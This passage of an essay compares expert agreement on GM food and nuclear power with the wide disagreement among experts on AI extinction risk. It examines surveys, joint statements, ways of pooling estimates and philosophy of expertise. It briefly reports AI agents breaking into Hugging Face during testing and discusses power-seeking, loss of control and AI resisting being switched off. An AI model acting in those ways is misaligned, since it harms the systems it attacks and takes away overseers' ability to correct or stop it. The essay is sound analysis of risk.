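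Researchers find it easier to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. Agreement on these priorities doesn't imply agreement on the size of the risk, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both want better ways to measure it.

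### Two public statements

The most famous joint statement on AI risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed.

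This is a policy claim, which implies that the risk is large enough to matter but not how large it is. A person who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could honestly sign it, because that amounts to eight million expected deaths. The statement does show that some people at the top of the field and the industry are concerned about extinction. Like the list of scientists who denied a consensus on GM safety, it can't show what share of experts agree.

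The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, goes much further. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Bengio and Hinton signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not. More than 100,000 people soon signed, most of them members of the public. The celebrities who signed included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

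The statement also makes a policy claim, but one that depends on a future claim about safety. It doesn't define "broad", but on any ordinary reading the condition is far from met, because many of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, much as regulators do with new GM crops, but those regulators let companies grow experimental plants to gather the evidence. Supporters of a ban would have to explain how researchers could show that superintelligence is safe without building any, and opponents would have to explain how anyone could test it safely.

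### Researchers who reject the framing

Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01% and thinks the worried researchers misunderstand both AI and intelligence. He argues that language models understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, and he expects future systems to pursue objectives that people give them, within limits that engineers build in. He compares today's worries to demanding in 1925 that someone make transatlantic jets safe, before there were any jets for engineers to improve.

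The usual reply to the point about domination is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power without any wish to dominate, because power helps with almost any other goal. The comparison with jets is stronger, but it assumes that early AI failures will be small enough to learn from. Aircraft crashes killed hundreds of people at a time, a small enough loss for the industry to survive its mistakes. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI will also have early failures that serve as warnings.

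In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so because factories had to reorganise around it. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a system can be brilliant at a task and still do little damage if nobody gives it authority over anything important. They expect companies and regulators to demand a good record on minor jobs before trusting AI with major ones, and they think a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail those early trials. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative and distrust attempts to put a probability on it. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict who can build AI, because they fear such restrictions would concentrate power.

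The evidence on adoption mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but Bengio and colleagues cite American figures that range from 18% use in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The UN panel also compares AI with electricity in factories. The Hugging Face break-in counts somewhat against their argument about control, because the agents did their damage during training and testing, before anyone had decided to trust them with a job. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security would have prevented it, and the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson.

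In November 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published a list of points of agreement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast and may kill everyone. Both sides agreed that if AI far more capable than today's arrived and spread within a few years, it would not be a normal technology. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen.

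Other critics object more to how the panel assigns blame than to its predictions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the break-in, which the panel treated mainly as a failure to align a model, was a failure of corporate oversight that existing liability law could address. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, similarly objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. Both criticisms could be right even if the danger is great. A company can be negligent and its model misaligned at the same time, and suing the company afterwards helps only if the harm is limited enough that courts still function.

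### The 2025 survey on scaling

Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts about language models. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. It found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. About 70% opposed halting research on general intelligence until there is a way to control it fully. Seven months later, the Statement on Superintelligence called for nearly the opposite.

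AI has progressed very fast since then. According to the UN panel, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and the length of some software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because they thought the methods of early 2025 were nearing their limits was mistaken.

The 76% could still be right about the narrower question. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from letting models use more computing power while working on an answer, and less from size alone. This supports the respondents' view if "scaling" means building bigger models. But developers were already using both techniques when the survey came out, so the techniques may well count as "current approaches". High scores in mathematics and programming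 also don't prove general intelligence, and there is no agreed test that would settle the survey's question.

Even if "unlikely" is the correct answer, it is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. The respondents were judging one route to general intelligence, and other routes may work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to be good at hacking but did not need to match humans at everything.

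## Why experts agree more on GM food and nuclear power than on AI

Researchers asked a different question in each of the six cases, which explains some of the gap in agreement between AI and the older technologies. The table gives one main result for each case.

| Question, shortened | Who counted as an expert | Measure of agreement | Result | Evidence behind the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is GM food generally safe to eat? | 3,748 members of the AAAS | Share giving the same answer | 88% yes, 11% no | Feeding trials, livestock records, national disease rates |
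| Is nuclear power more harmful than other electricity sources on the EU's list? | 32 advisers on radiation protection | Vote on an opinion broadly accepting that it is not | 28 to 1, with 3 abstentions | Measured emissions, past accidents, engineering calculations |
| Which model of cancer risk is most likely correct at small radiation doses? | About 870 US laboratory staff and 870 members of a campaign network | Share choosing the same model | 70% and 48% chose a threshold | Bomb survivors and nuclear workers, cell biology |
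| What is the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment? | 1,321 authors of AI papers | Interquartile range | Median 5%, range 19 points | Arguments, experience with present systems |
| What is the chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100? | About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters | Gap between group medians | 12% and 2.13% | Arguments, trends in AI, past disasters |
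| How likely is a loss of control of AI? | Over 100 contributors to the International AI Safety Report | Written description | Opinion "varies greatly" | Tests of present models, predictions about later ones |

How much experts appear to agree depends heavily on the form of the question. In the AI Impacts survey, at least three-quarters of participants put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 24% or less. If AI Impacts had asked whether AI will probably cause such an outcome, a large majority would have said no, and the result might have looked like the consensus on GM food. If Pew had asked scientists for the probability that GM food causes some serious disease nobody has noticed yet, their answers would probably have varied widely too.

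In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén suggests that there is consensus on a probability when a large enough share of the estimates fall within a small margin of some number. In the AI Impacts survey, at least three-quarters of the answers fall within 12 percentage points of 12%. But with that margin, Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% would also agree with an estimate of 20%. A better test for rare disasters is whether estimates lie within a factor of two or ten of each other, and by that standard AI researchers are far from agreement.

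### Records, comparisons and methods

Experts on GM food and nuclear power have long records to examine. Americans have eaten food from GM soybeans and maize since 1996, and the world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Reactor experience built up quickly because hundreds of reactors run at the same time, and a meltdown in one doesn't stop the rest. There is only one human species, so evidence about extinction risk accumulates one year at a time and would end with the first failure. About 6,000 years without extinction or disempowerment would be needed as significant evidence, by the usual 5% standard, that the risk of either is below 0.05% a year. That rate is the AI Impacts median of 5% spread over a century.

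Questions about GM food and nuclear power are also easier to answer because researchers can make comparisons. Someone who feeds GM maize to one group of rats and ordinary maize to another only needs to know whether the groups' tumour rates differ, and errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. Even if nuclear power's true death rate were several times the estimate, coal's would still be far higher. Researchers can't test the risk from superhuman AI this way because they have no groups of civilisations with and without it to compare.

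The verdict on GM food covers only products already on sale. AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction are judging systems that don't exist yet, so they have to imagine the design, the owners and the safeguards. Two researchers can agree about every existing system and still give very different estimates because they imagine different future systems.

When toxicologists disagree, they often know what experiment would help. Critics of Séralini's rat study said that ten rats per group were too few, and Steinberg's team ran a trial with fifty. Its results left less to argue about, at least for the maize itself. Sceptics and worried experts spent eight weeks looking for a similar test of AI risk and found nothing nearly as useful. One of their best candidates would have narrowed the typical gap between opponents' risk estimates by about one percentage point.

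Dellsén describes historian of science Thomas Kuhn's well-known explanation for this kind of difference. Scientists in a mature discipline share a paradigm, meaning the theories, definitions, methods and model solutions they take for granted, so they tend to accept the same new claims. When scientists don't share a paradigm, their disagreements last. Toxicologists share one, but people who estimate AI risk come from machine learning, forecasting, philosophy and other fields, and they haven't agreed on which methods to use.

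Trust also affects how much experts agree, because few scientists examine the evidence on any one question themselves and the rest mostly rely on those who did. If those few disagree, the others may stay divided. An AI researcher who wants to defer to people who have thought hard about extinction will find that safety leaders give a median estimate of 25%, while LeCun puts the risk at almost zero.

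### Whether experts have had a chance to learn

Long experience doesn't always make someone a good judge. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds, expected to disagree about expertise but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to provide reliable clues, and enough practice and feedback for people to learn them. A fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse because burning buildings usually give warning signs and the commander has seen many fires.

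Another psychologist, Shanteau, argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that competence depends heavily on the task. In his comparison of professions, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. The successful groups mostly judged predictable things and learned when they were wrong, whereas the unsuccessful ones often had to predict what people would do. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal, and give the example of weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail.

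In all three technologies, experts can check their judgments on some questions much better than on others. Toxicologists have tested a great many substances on animals, but they have had little chance to learn what a food does to people over forty years. Reactor operators get constant feedback on routine emissions, but most will never see a severe accident. The engineers who underestimated the tsunami risk at Fukushima learned of their error only when the tsunami struck. Radiation scientists can check their predictions for doses of 1,000 mSv but not for doses of 1 mSv.

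AI researchers can measure a new model's performance almost as soon as they train it, but they have had no feedback on their estimates of extinction risk. To make those estimates, they must predict how companies, governments and unfamiliar machines will behave, which is closer to an intelligence analyst's work than an astronomer's.

Kahneman and Klein are pessimistic about long-range forecasts. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, who predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. If so, nobody has the skill to justify confidence in LeCun's estimate of the risk from AI, which is below 0.01%, or in Roman Yampolskiy's, which is above 99%. Superforecasters are not much better placed, because they earned their reputations on questions that were resolved much sooner. Long-range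 forecasting may not be impossible for AI, since some of what matters, such as the growth of computing power, has followed fairly steady trends, but those trends are little help in predicting what goals a very capable system would have.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their argument applies less to a committee that spends months reading trials than to a researcher who fills in a fifteen-minute survey. Most of the scientists who told Pew that GM food is safe presumably answered quickly too, but they could rely on the verdicts of committees that had studied the trials at length. AI researchers have no equivalent verdict on the risk of extinction.

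### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria caused ulcers, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies profited from patients who took antacids indefinitely. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics.

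The philosopher Boaz Miller uses this example to show that unrelated biases can all favor the same conclusion. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), he argues that we should attribute a consensus to knowledge only if knowledge explains it better than luck, bias or convenience does. Knowledge is likely to be the better explanation when the experts share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the experts differ in their backgrounds and interests.

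The consensus on GM food does fairly well on these conditions. Chemical analyses, feeding trials, livestock records and disease rates all have different weaknesses. The scientists who accept the consensus include many in Europe, where much of the public rejects GM crops. The consensus does worst on shared standards, since Hilbeck and the other critics would demand longer studies before calling any GM food safe.

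Measurements support the claim that nuclear reactors do little harm in normal operation, and critics with opposite leanings mostly accept it. But the historical record on accidents conflicts with the engineers' calculations.

Experts agree on what to assume about small radiation doses. Miller and Dellsén both distinguish believing a claim from accepting it as a basis for work, and regulators need only accept the linear no-threshold model to use it. Miller also cites a case of feigned agreement in radiation science, a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. The historian John Beatty found that the geneticists feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject, and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

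These conditions help to explain why there is no expert consensus on extinction from AI. Survey participants may not even mean the same thing by "disempowerment", and in the eight-week collaboration, the sceptics and the worried experts reasoned from different starting points. AI experts and superforecasters do agree that AI will probably cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That agreement meets the conditions more easily, because the two groups have different training, answered the same clearly defined question, and could draw on a record of cyberattacks and software failures.

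Some dissent can make a consensus more convincing. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, imagines a layperson who knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and wonders about the other 49. If the theory is true and each of the 49 has a 90% chance of independently accepting it, about 44 of them will, bringing the total to 95. The chance that all 49 accept it is only about 0.6%. The layperson also allows a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly everyone copies the majority. If all 100 experts agree, groupthink becomes a serious explanation, because independent experts would so rarely be unanimous. In this example, the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it, and unanimous agreement supports it only about as much as agreement among 86.

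The exact figures depend on Dellsén's assumptions, so we can't use them to measure how strongly Pew's 88% supports the safety of GM food. But they suggest that the 11% who called GM food unsafe don't only count against the consensus, since their answers also show that scientists don't all copy one another. There is more reason to worry about copying among the seven organisations that unanimously judged GM food safe.

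Disagreement on related questions can also make a consensus more credible. Dellsén (2018), in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, reasons that experts who agree too easily would probably agree about everything in their field. Toxicologists who disagree strongly about glyphosate are therefore more believable when they agree about GM maize. The argument applies only within a field, so ecologists' worries about releasing GM crops add little support to the claim that the crops are safe to eat.

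### Funding, training and pressure to conform

A sceptic could say that experts agree on GM food and nuclear power because industry pays for the research. Miller asks readers to imagine that every kind of study finds passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. Their agreement would lose most of its value as evidence.

Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, looked for such an effect in 94 studies of the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. All 41 studies with an author from a company that stood to benefit were favourable, compared with 39 of the other 53. Companies may have influenced the results, or dropped unpromising products before anyone wrote a paper about them. Among the 37 studies with no conflict of interest, 27 were favourable and eight unfavourable,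 though an unfavourable result could just mean that the food was less nutritious. The favourable share was 85% across all 94 studies and 73% among these 37, so industry seems to have enlarged a majority that would have existed anyway.

Money can also influence which questions researchers ask. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined 672 papers on insect-killing GM crops. Of those they could classify, 40% had ties to a GM crop company. Favourable results were 49% more frequent among these than among the rest, partly because papers with company ties more often studied whether the crops kill pests and less often whether pests become resistant. These papers were about pest control, so they don't show bias in research on food safety. The paper also cites a link between conflicts of interest and results in nuclear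 research. The best check on such bias in the figures for nuclear power's normal operation is that a German agency and a Green-funded research group, neither with any reason to favour the industry, mostly did not dispute them.

Industry money has not been enough to make AI researchers agree that the risk is low, even though AI companies employ many leading researchers and have enormous sums at stake. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Funders who worry about AI also pay for safety research, and one of them paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Having different funders may make it easier for researchers to remain divided, in which case money would explain some of the disagreement.

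Shared training doesn't explain the contrast either, although it affects opinions. Physicists were more supportive of new reactors than scientists in general, and molecular biologists were less worried than ecologists about releasing GM crops. But AI Impacts recruited people who had published at six venues in a single field, and their answers still varied widely.

Pressure to conform is harder to dismiss. Dellsén notes that psychologists have found it is strongest when everyone else agrees and falls sharply once anyone dissents. It would therefore do more to strengthen an existing consensus, such as the one on GM food, than to create one on AI, where almost any estimate has respected researchers who share it. The pressure could still be strong within each camp on AI. Both sides in the eight-week collaboration would have paid close attention if people on their own side had changed their minds.

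*Value of independence between experts* adds that groups are less likely to accept a false claim if they criticise it from a wider range of viewpoints. This is a reason to give less weight to the 28 votes from radiation-protection advisers, who shared a profession. It is also a reason to give slightly more weight to the firm statements in the International AI Safety Report, since prominent sceptics commented on the drafts.

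### What a fair comparison would be

People usually compare GM food that is already eaten with AI that nobody has built. If we compare GM food with deployed AI instead, experts on AI look much more united. The International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems available in late 2025 could not cause a loss of control, which is the same kind of verdict as the one on GM food. On less extreme harms, 86% of AI Impacts participants thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The gap in agreement is therefore smaller, but most experts on GM food consider it safe, while most experts on AI expect trouble from it.

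Even this comparison is uneven. GM maize replaces ordinary maize, but it is hard to say what a chatbot replaces.

It seems fairer to compare disagreement among AI researchers with disagreement among experts on the older technologies before those had safety records. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of their own experiments, and scientists signed rival declarations on nuclear power. Reviewers of that year's Reactor Safety Study could not tell whether it overstated or understated the chance of an accident. Compared with those disputes, the disagreement about AI looks fairly normal for a young technology.

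However, nobody seems to have surveyed the scientists of 1975 for probabilities, so we can't tell whether their estimates were as scattered as those of AI experts. Choosing GM food and nuclear power also biases the comparison towards technologies that turned out well. Asbestos and leaded petrol were once new too, and the people who called them safe were wrong. Biologists could settle many of their doubts through a few uneventful years of laboratory work, but such years are less informative about AI because the next systems will be able to do things that the current ones can't.

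Much of the contrast between nuclear power and AI disappears when the question about nuclear power is also about severe accidents. Critics used the historical record to estimate a rate of deaths from nuclear accidents more than 250 times the rate engineers calculated for existing Western plants. In the eight-week collaboration, the two sides' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI were 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of 167, but the researchers had picked those people because they disagreed. The nuclear dispute matters less in practice, because even the higher estimate of 0.13 deaths per TWh is far below the 2.8 for gas. A government choosing between nuclear power and gas on safety could therefore make the same decision whichever estimate it believed. How much it restricted AI would probably depend heavily on whether it believed the 20% estimate or the 0.12%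 one.

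## Whether to defer to AI experts who disagree

Someone who wants to know whether food from GM maize is safe can rely on the National Academies. But AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from below 0.01% to above 99%, and deferring to experts doesn't help anyone choose among them. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), policy leaders have often deferred to an AI community that is itself deeply divided. After the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. That was roughly true of the signatories, but many other AI experts disagreed.

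A layperson could combine the experts' estimates, look for the experts who seem most trustworthy, conclude that nobody is an expert on this question, or work through the arguments alone. Thoughtful people defend each approach, but all four have problems when applied to AI.

### Combining the estimates

Conciliationism is the view that if you learn that someone as able and well informed as you disagrees with you, you should move towards their opinion. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for an extreme version, in which you give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one of your equals.

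He imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have heard all of each other's reasons, and Adam still gives an 80% chance that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice gives 40%. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees, so he has no reason to favour either of them and should say 60%. Over thousands of trees, he would be more accurate this way than if he always leaned towards Adam. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows about the two of them, so he should say 60% too. If Adam stayed closer to 80% because the leaves look like oak leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are why he said 80% in the first place.

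A layperson asking about AI is in Oliver's position. Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

The hard part of deferring to experts is deciding who they are. In the early 1940s, someone might have asked whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any existing one. As Lewis notes, explosives experts would probably have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. For catastrophic risk from AI, the median estimate was 5% among AI researchers, 25% among safety leaders and 0.38% among superforecasters. The questions differed somewhat, but the choice of group matters a great deal, and making it takes the kind of judgement that a modest person hoped to avoid by deferring. The narrowest specialists aren't always the right choice. Most philosophers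 are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are keener to study religion. Similarly, safety leaders may have chosen their field because they were already worried about AI.

Lewis suggests checking whether one group persuades the other when they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI, and neither side changed its view much in eight weeks of argument. Lewis accepts that on some subjects nobody can tell which camp is closer to the truth, and says that people should then be very unsure and not expect to do better by judging for themselves. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give the layperson an estimate of the risk.

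Conciliation can also distort the evidence for everyone else. Suppose Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and moves from 40% to 60%, while Adam stays at 80%. An outsider who averages their answers gets 70%, which gives Adam's original opinion three times the weight of hers. Lewis wants people to report two figures, one for their own impression and one that allows for other people's views. A survey of AI researchers that collects only one number from each person can't separate the two.

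### Two ways to pool 0.12% and 20%

Anyone who wants a single number needs a rule for combining the experts' estimates, and the choice of rule can affect the result as much as the choice of experts. After their eight weeks together, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 10%.

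The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 times 832 is about 58, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58, or a probability of about 1.7%.

| Two estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% (the collaboration's medians) | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% and 20% (a sceptic a hundred times more confident) | 10% | 0.17% |
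| 0.01% and 99% (roughly LeCun and Yampolskiy) | 50% | 9% |
| 1% and 5% (two invented toxicologists on whether a GM food is harmful) | 3% | 2.3% |

Averaging probabilities is right when one of several rival accounts is true and nobody knows which, according to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) in *Every pooling rule has its world*. *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies this to experts. If there is an even chance that the expert who says 20% is right, that possibility alone adds ten percentage points to the average, however low the other expert's estimate is. Averaging also keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging gives each outcome a third, while the geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%.

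People who prefer the geometric mean can rescale the results to add up to 100%. But then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

The case for the geometric mean is that an expert who gives a very low probability may know something the others don't. The average in the table stays at 10% even when the sceptic becomes a hundred times more confident. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which calls the method logarithmic pooling, reports that it typically does better than averaging on real data. Tammet and colleagues also describe some situations in which it is exactly right, such as when two experts have separate evidence and both are overconfident to a particular degree. Its weakness is that one person with an extreme answer can move the result almost anywhere. If a single participant in a survey says 0%, the pooled estimate is zero, whatever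 the other thousand say.

A third option is to multiply the odds together, as the simple voting model does for yes-or-no questions. This method requires that the experts started from the same probability and then found separate evidence. For 0.12% and 20%, it gives 0.03% if both started at 50%, 2.9% if they started at 1%, and 23% if they started at 0.1%. None of these figures means much, because the sceptics and the worried experts had read much the same material and started from very different probabilities.

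The arithmetic mean fits this dispute best, because the two sides mostly disagreed about how the world works, which looks like a choice between rival accounts. The geometric mean has a good record on questions that somebody could later check, but nobody can check it on extinction. But equal weights assume that each side is equally likely to be right, and the only reason for them here is that the researchers recruited eleven people for each side. Equal weights give 10%, while someone who thought the sceptics nine times as likely to be right would get 2.1%, so it would be wrong to report 10% as what experts believe.

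Pooling experts' opinions makes sense only if they disagree about facts, since averaging people's values does not bring anyone closer to a truth. The disagreement about AI seems to be factual. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that they differed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals.

Few people argue about which rule to use for pooling expert estimates on GM food, because the toxicologists' estimates in the table are close together and every sensible rule gives nearly the same answer. The choice of rule would matter more if scientists gave widely scattered probabilities for some undiscovered harm, but people don't normally wait for such a figure before deciding to eat GM food.

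### Choosing which experts to trust

A layperson could try to work out which experts deserve more trust instead of combining everyone's opinions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who can't judge the subject can choose between two people who claim to know it. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert makes, how many other experts agree with each, how others appraise the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and how often each expert has been right.

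Goldman thinks a novice can learn from a debate without following the technical points. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to respond, the first probably knows more, though a quick talker can give the same impression. Neither side of the AI debate clearly wins by this test, and in the collaboration each could summarise the other's case well. Less engaged researchers do worse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey in which 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Someone who doesn't know the main argument for a danger is poorly placed to judge whether it fails. This is a reason to give less weight to the typical unworried researcher, but not to well-read sceptics. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from a single fellowship, knew slightly less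 about machine learning than their colleagues.

Additional experts who agree strengthen the case for a claim only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman argues that a colleague's agreement adds evidence only if the colleague would have been less likely to agree had the expert been wrong. Suppose one expert's opinion makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of a claim. If a colleague agrees with that expert 80% of the time, whether or not the expert is right, the colleague's agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If the colleague checks the reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when the expert is right but only 45% when the expert is wrong, agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1.

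By that standard, both camps on AI deserve less weight than their size suggests. Field found that opinions clustered. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. When asked to rate their agreement that we could always switch AI off on a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. These clusters could come from careful reasoning or from people adopting their colleagues' whole outlook.

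Others' appraisals of an expert usually take the form of credentials, which don't settle this disagreement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI and LeCun is not. Hinton, who also has a Nobel Prize, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 50%. The prize committees were judging discoveries about neural networks and had no reason to ask whether the winners could predict what governments and machines would do decades later.

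An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, financial interests point in several directions, since company researchers and safety researchers both have money at stake. Experts also have biases apart from money. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that people often go into AI because they think it will change the world, and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment among people who work on safety. Hinton gave up one financial reason to stay quiet when he left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI.

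Goldman considers track records potentially the best evidence of which experts to trust, because predictions that only an expert could make often become easy for anyone to check. Few people today could say whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Track records are of limited use with AI, because forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

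A novice who applied all five tests could reasonably discount the most extreme answers, since nobody has a track record that would justify near-certainty either way. The remaining estimates of the risk would still range from well under 1% to 20% or more.

One serious objection to Goldman's approach is that applying his tests takes expertise. To tell whether an expert has answered an objection or just changed the subject, you have to understand both the objection and the answer. Goldman's best reply is that some successes, such as correctly predicting an eclipse, are obvious to everyone. Once novices have identified a few real experts that way, they can ask those experts whom else to trust. This works for astronomy and medicine, but it can't start with human extinction from AI, because no one has yet had an obvious success at predicting it.

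### Denying that anyone is an expert

Perhaps there is nobody to defer to, as Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in a 2024 essay, at least for government policy. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will occur. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also note that the estimates vary widely. Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1%.

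A forecaster who asks to be trusted because of a good record may still wildly overestimate the chance of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If the two forecast different sets of events of all kinds, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for a common scoring method to reliably show which was better.

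Their number depends a lot on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be. Someone could run such a test, but it would show who is good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this skill need not carry over to forecasts about superhuman machines.

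They also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone can know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, so high estimates need more scrutiny than low ones. That principle is defensible for lawmakers, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. Governments don't always follow it, since they expect companies to show that a new medicine or GM crop is safe before selling it. The essay also advises anyone who must use these forecasts to prefer the superforecasters'. That advice now looks weaker in one respect,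 because superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress by more than the specialists did.

Holden Karnofsky agreed that the expertise is missing but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *AI Timelines*, written in 2021 when he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, he says that no field of experts studies when AI might transform the world. That is a different question from extinction, but it has the same lack of experts. An answer would draw on machine learning, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and no job or degree covers them all. He thinks relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar-power or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects.

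Karnofsky admits that the people who discuss these questions are a small, insular group of similar people, but he doesn't think the rest of us should wait for a mature field to reach a consensus. He argues that AI could arrive first, much as COVID-19 spread while institutions were still working out how to respond. He also argues that people who ignore every claim that lacks a consensus will never be early to anything important, and that acting on an idea attracts critics who may find the flaw in it.

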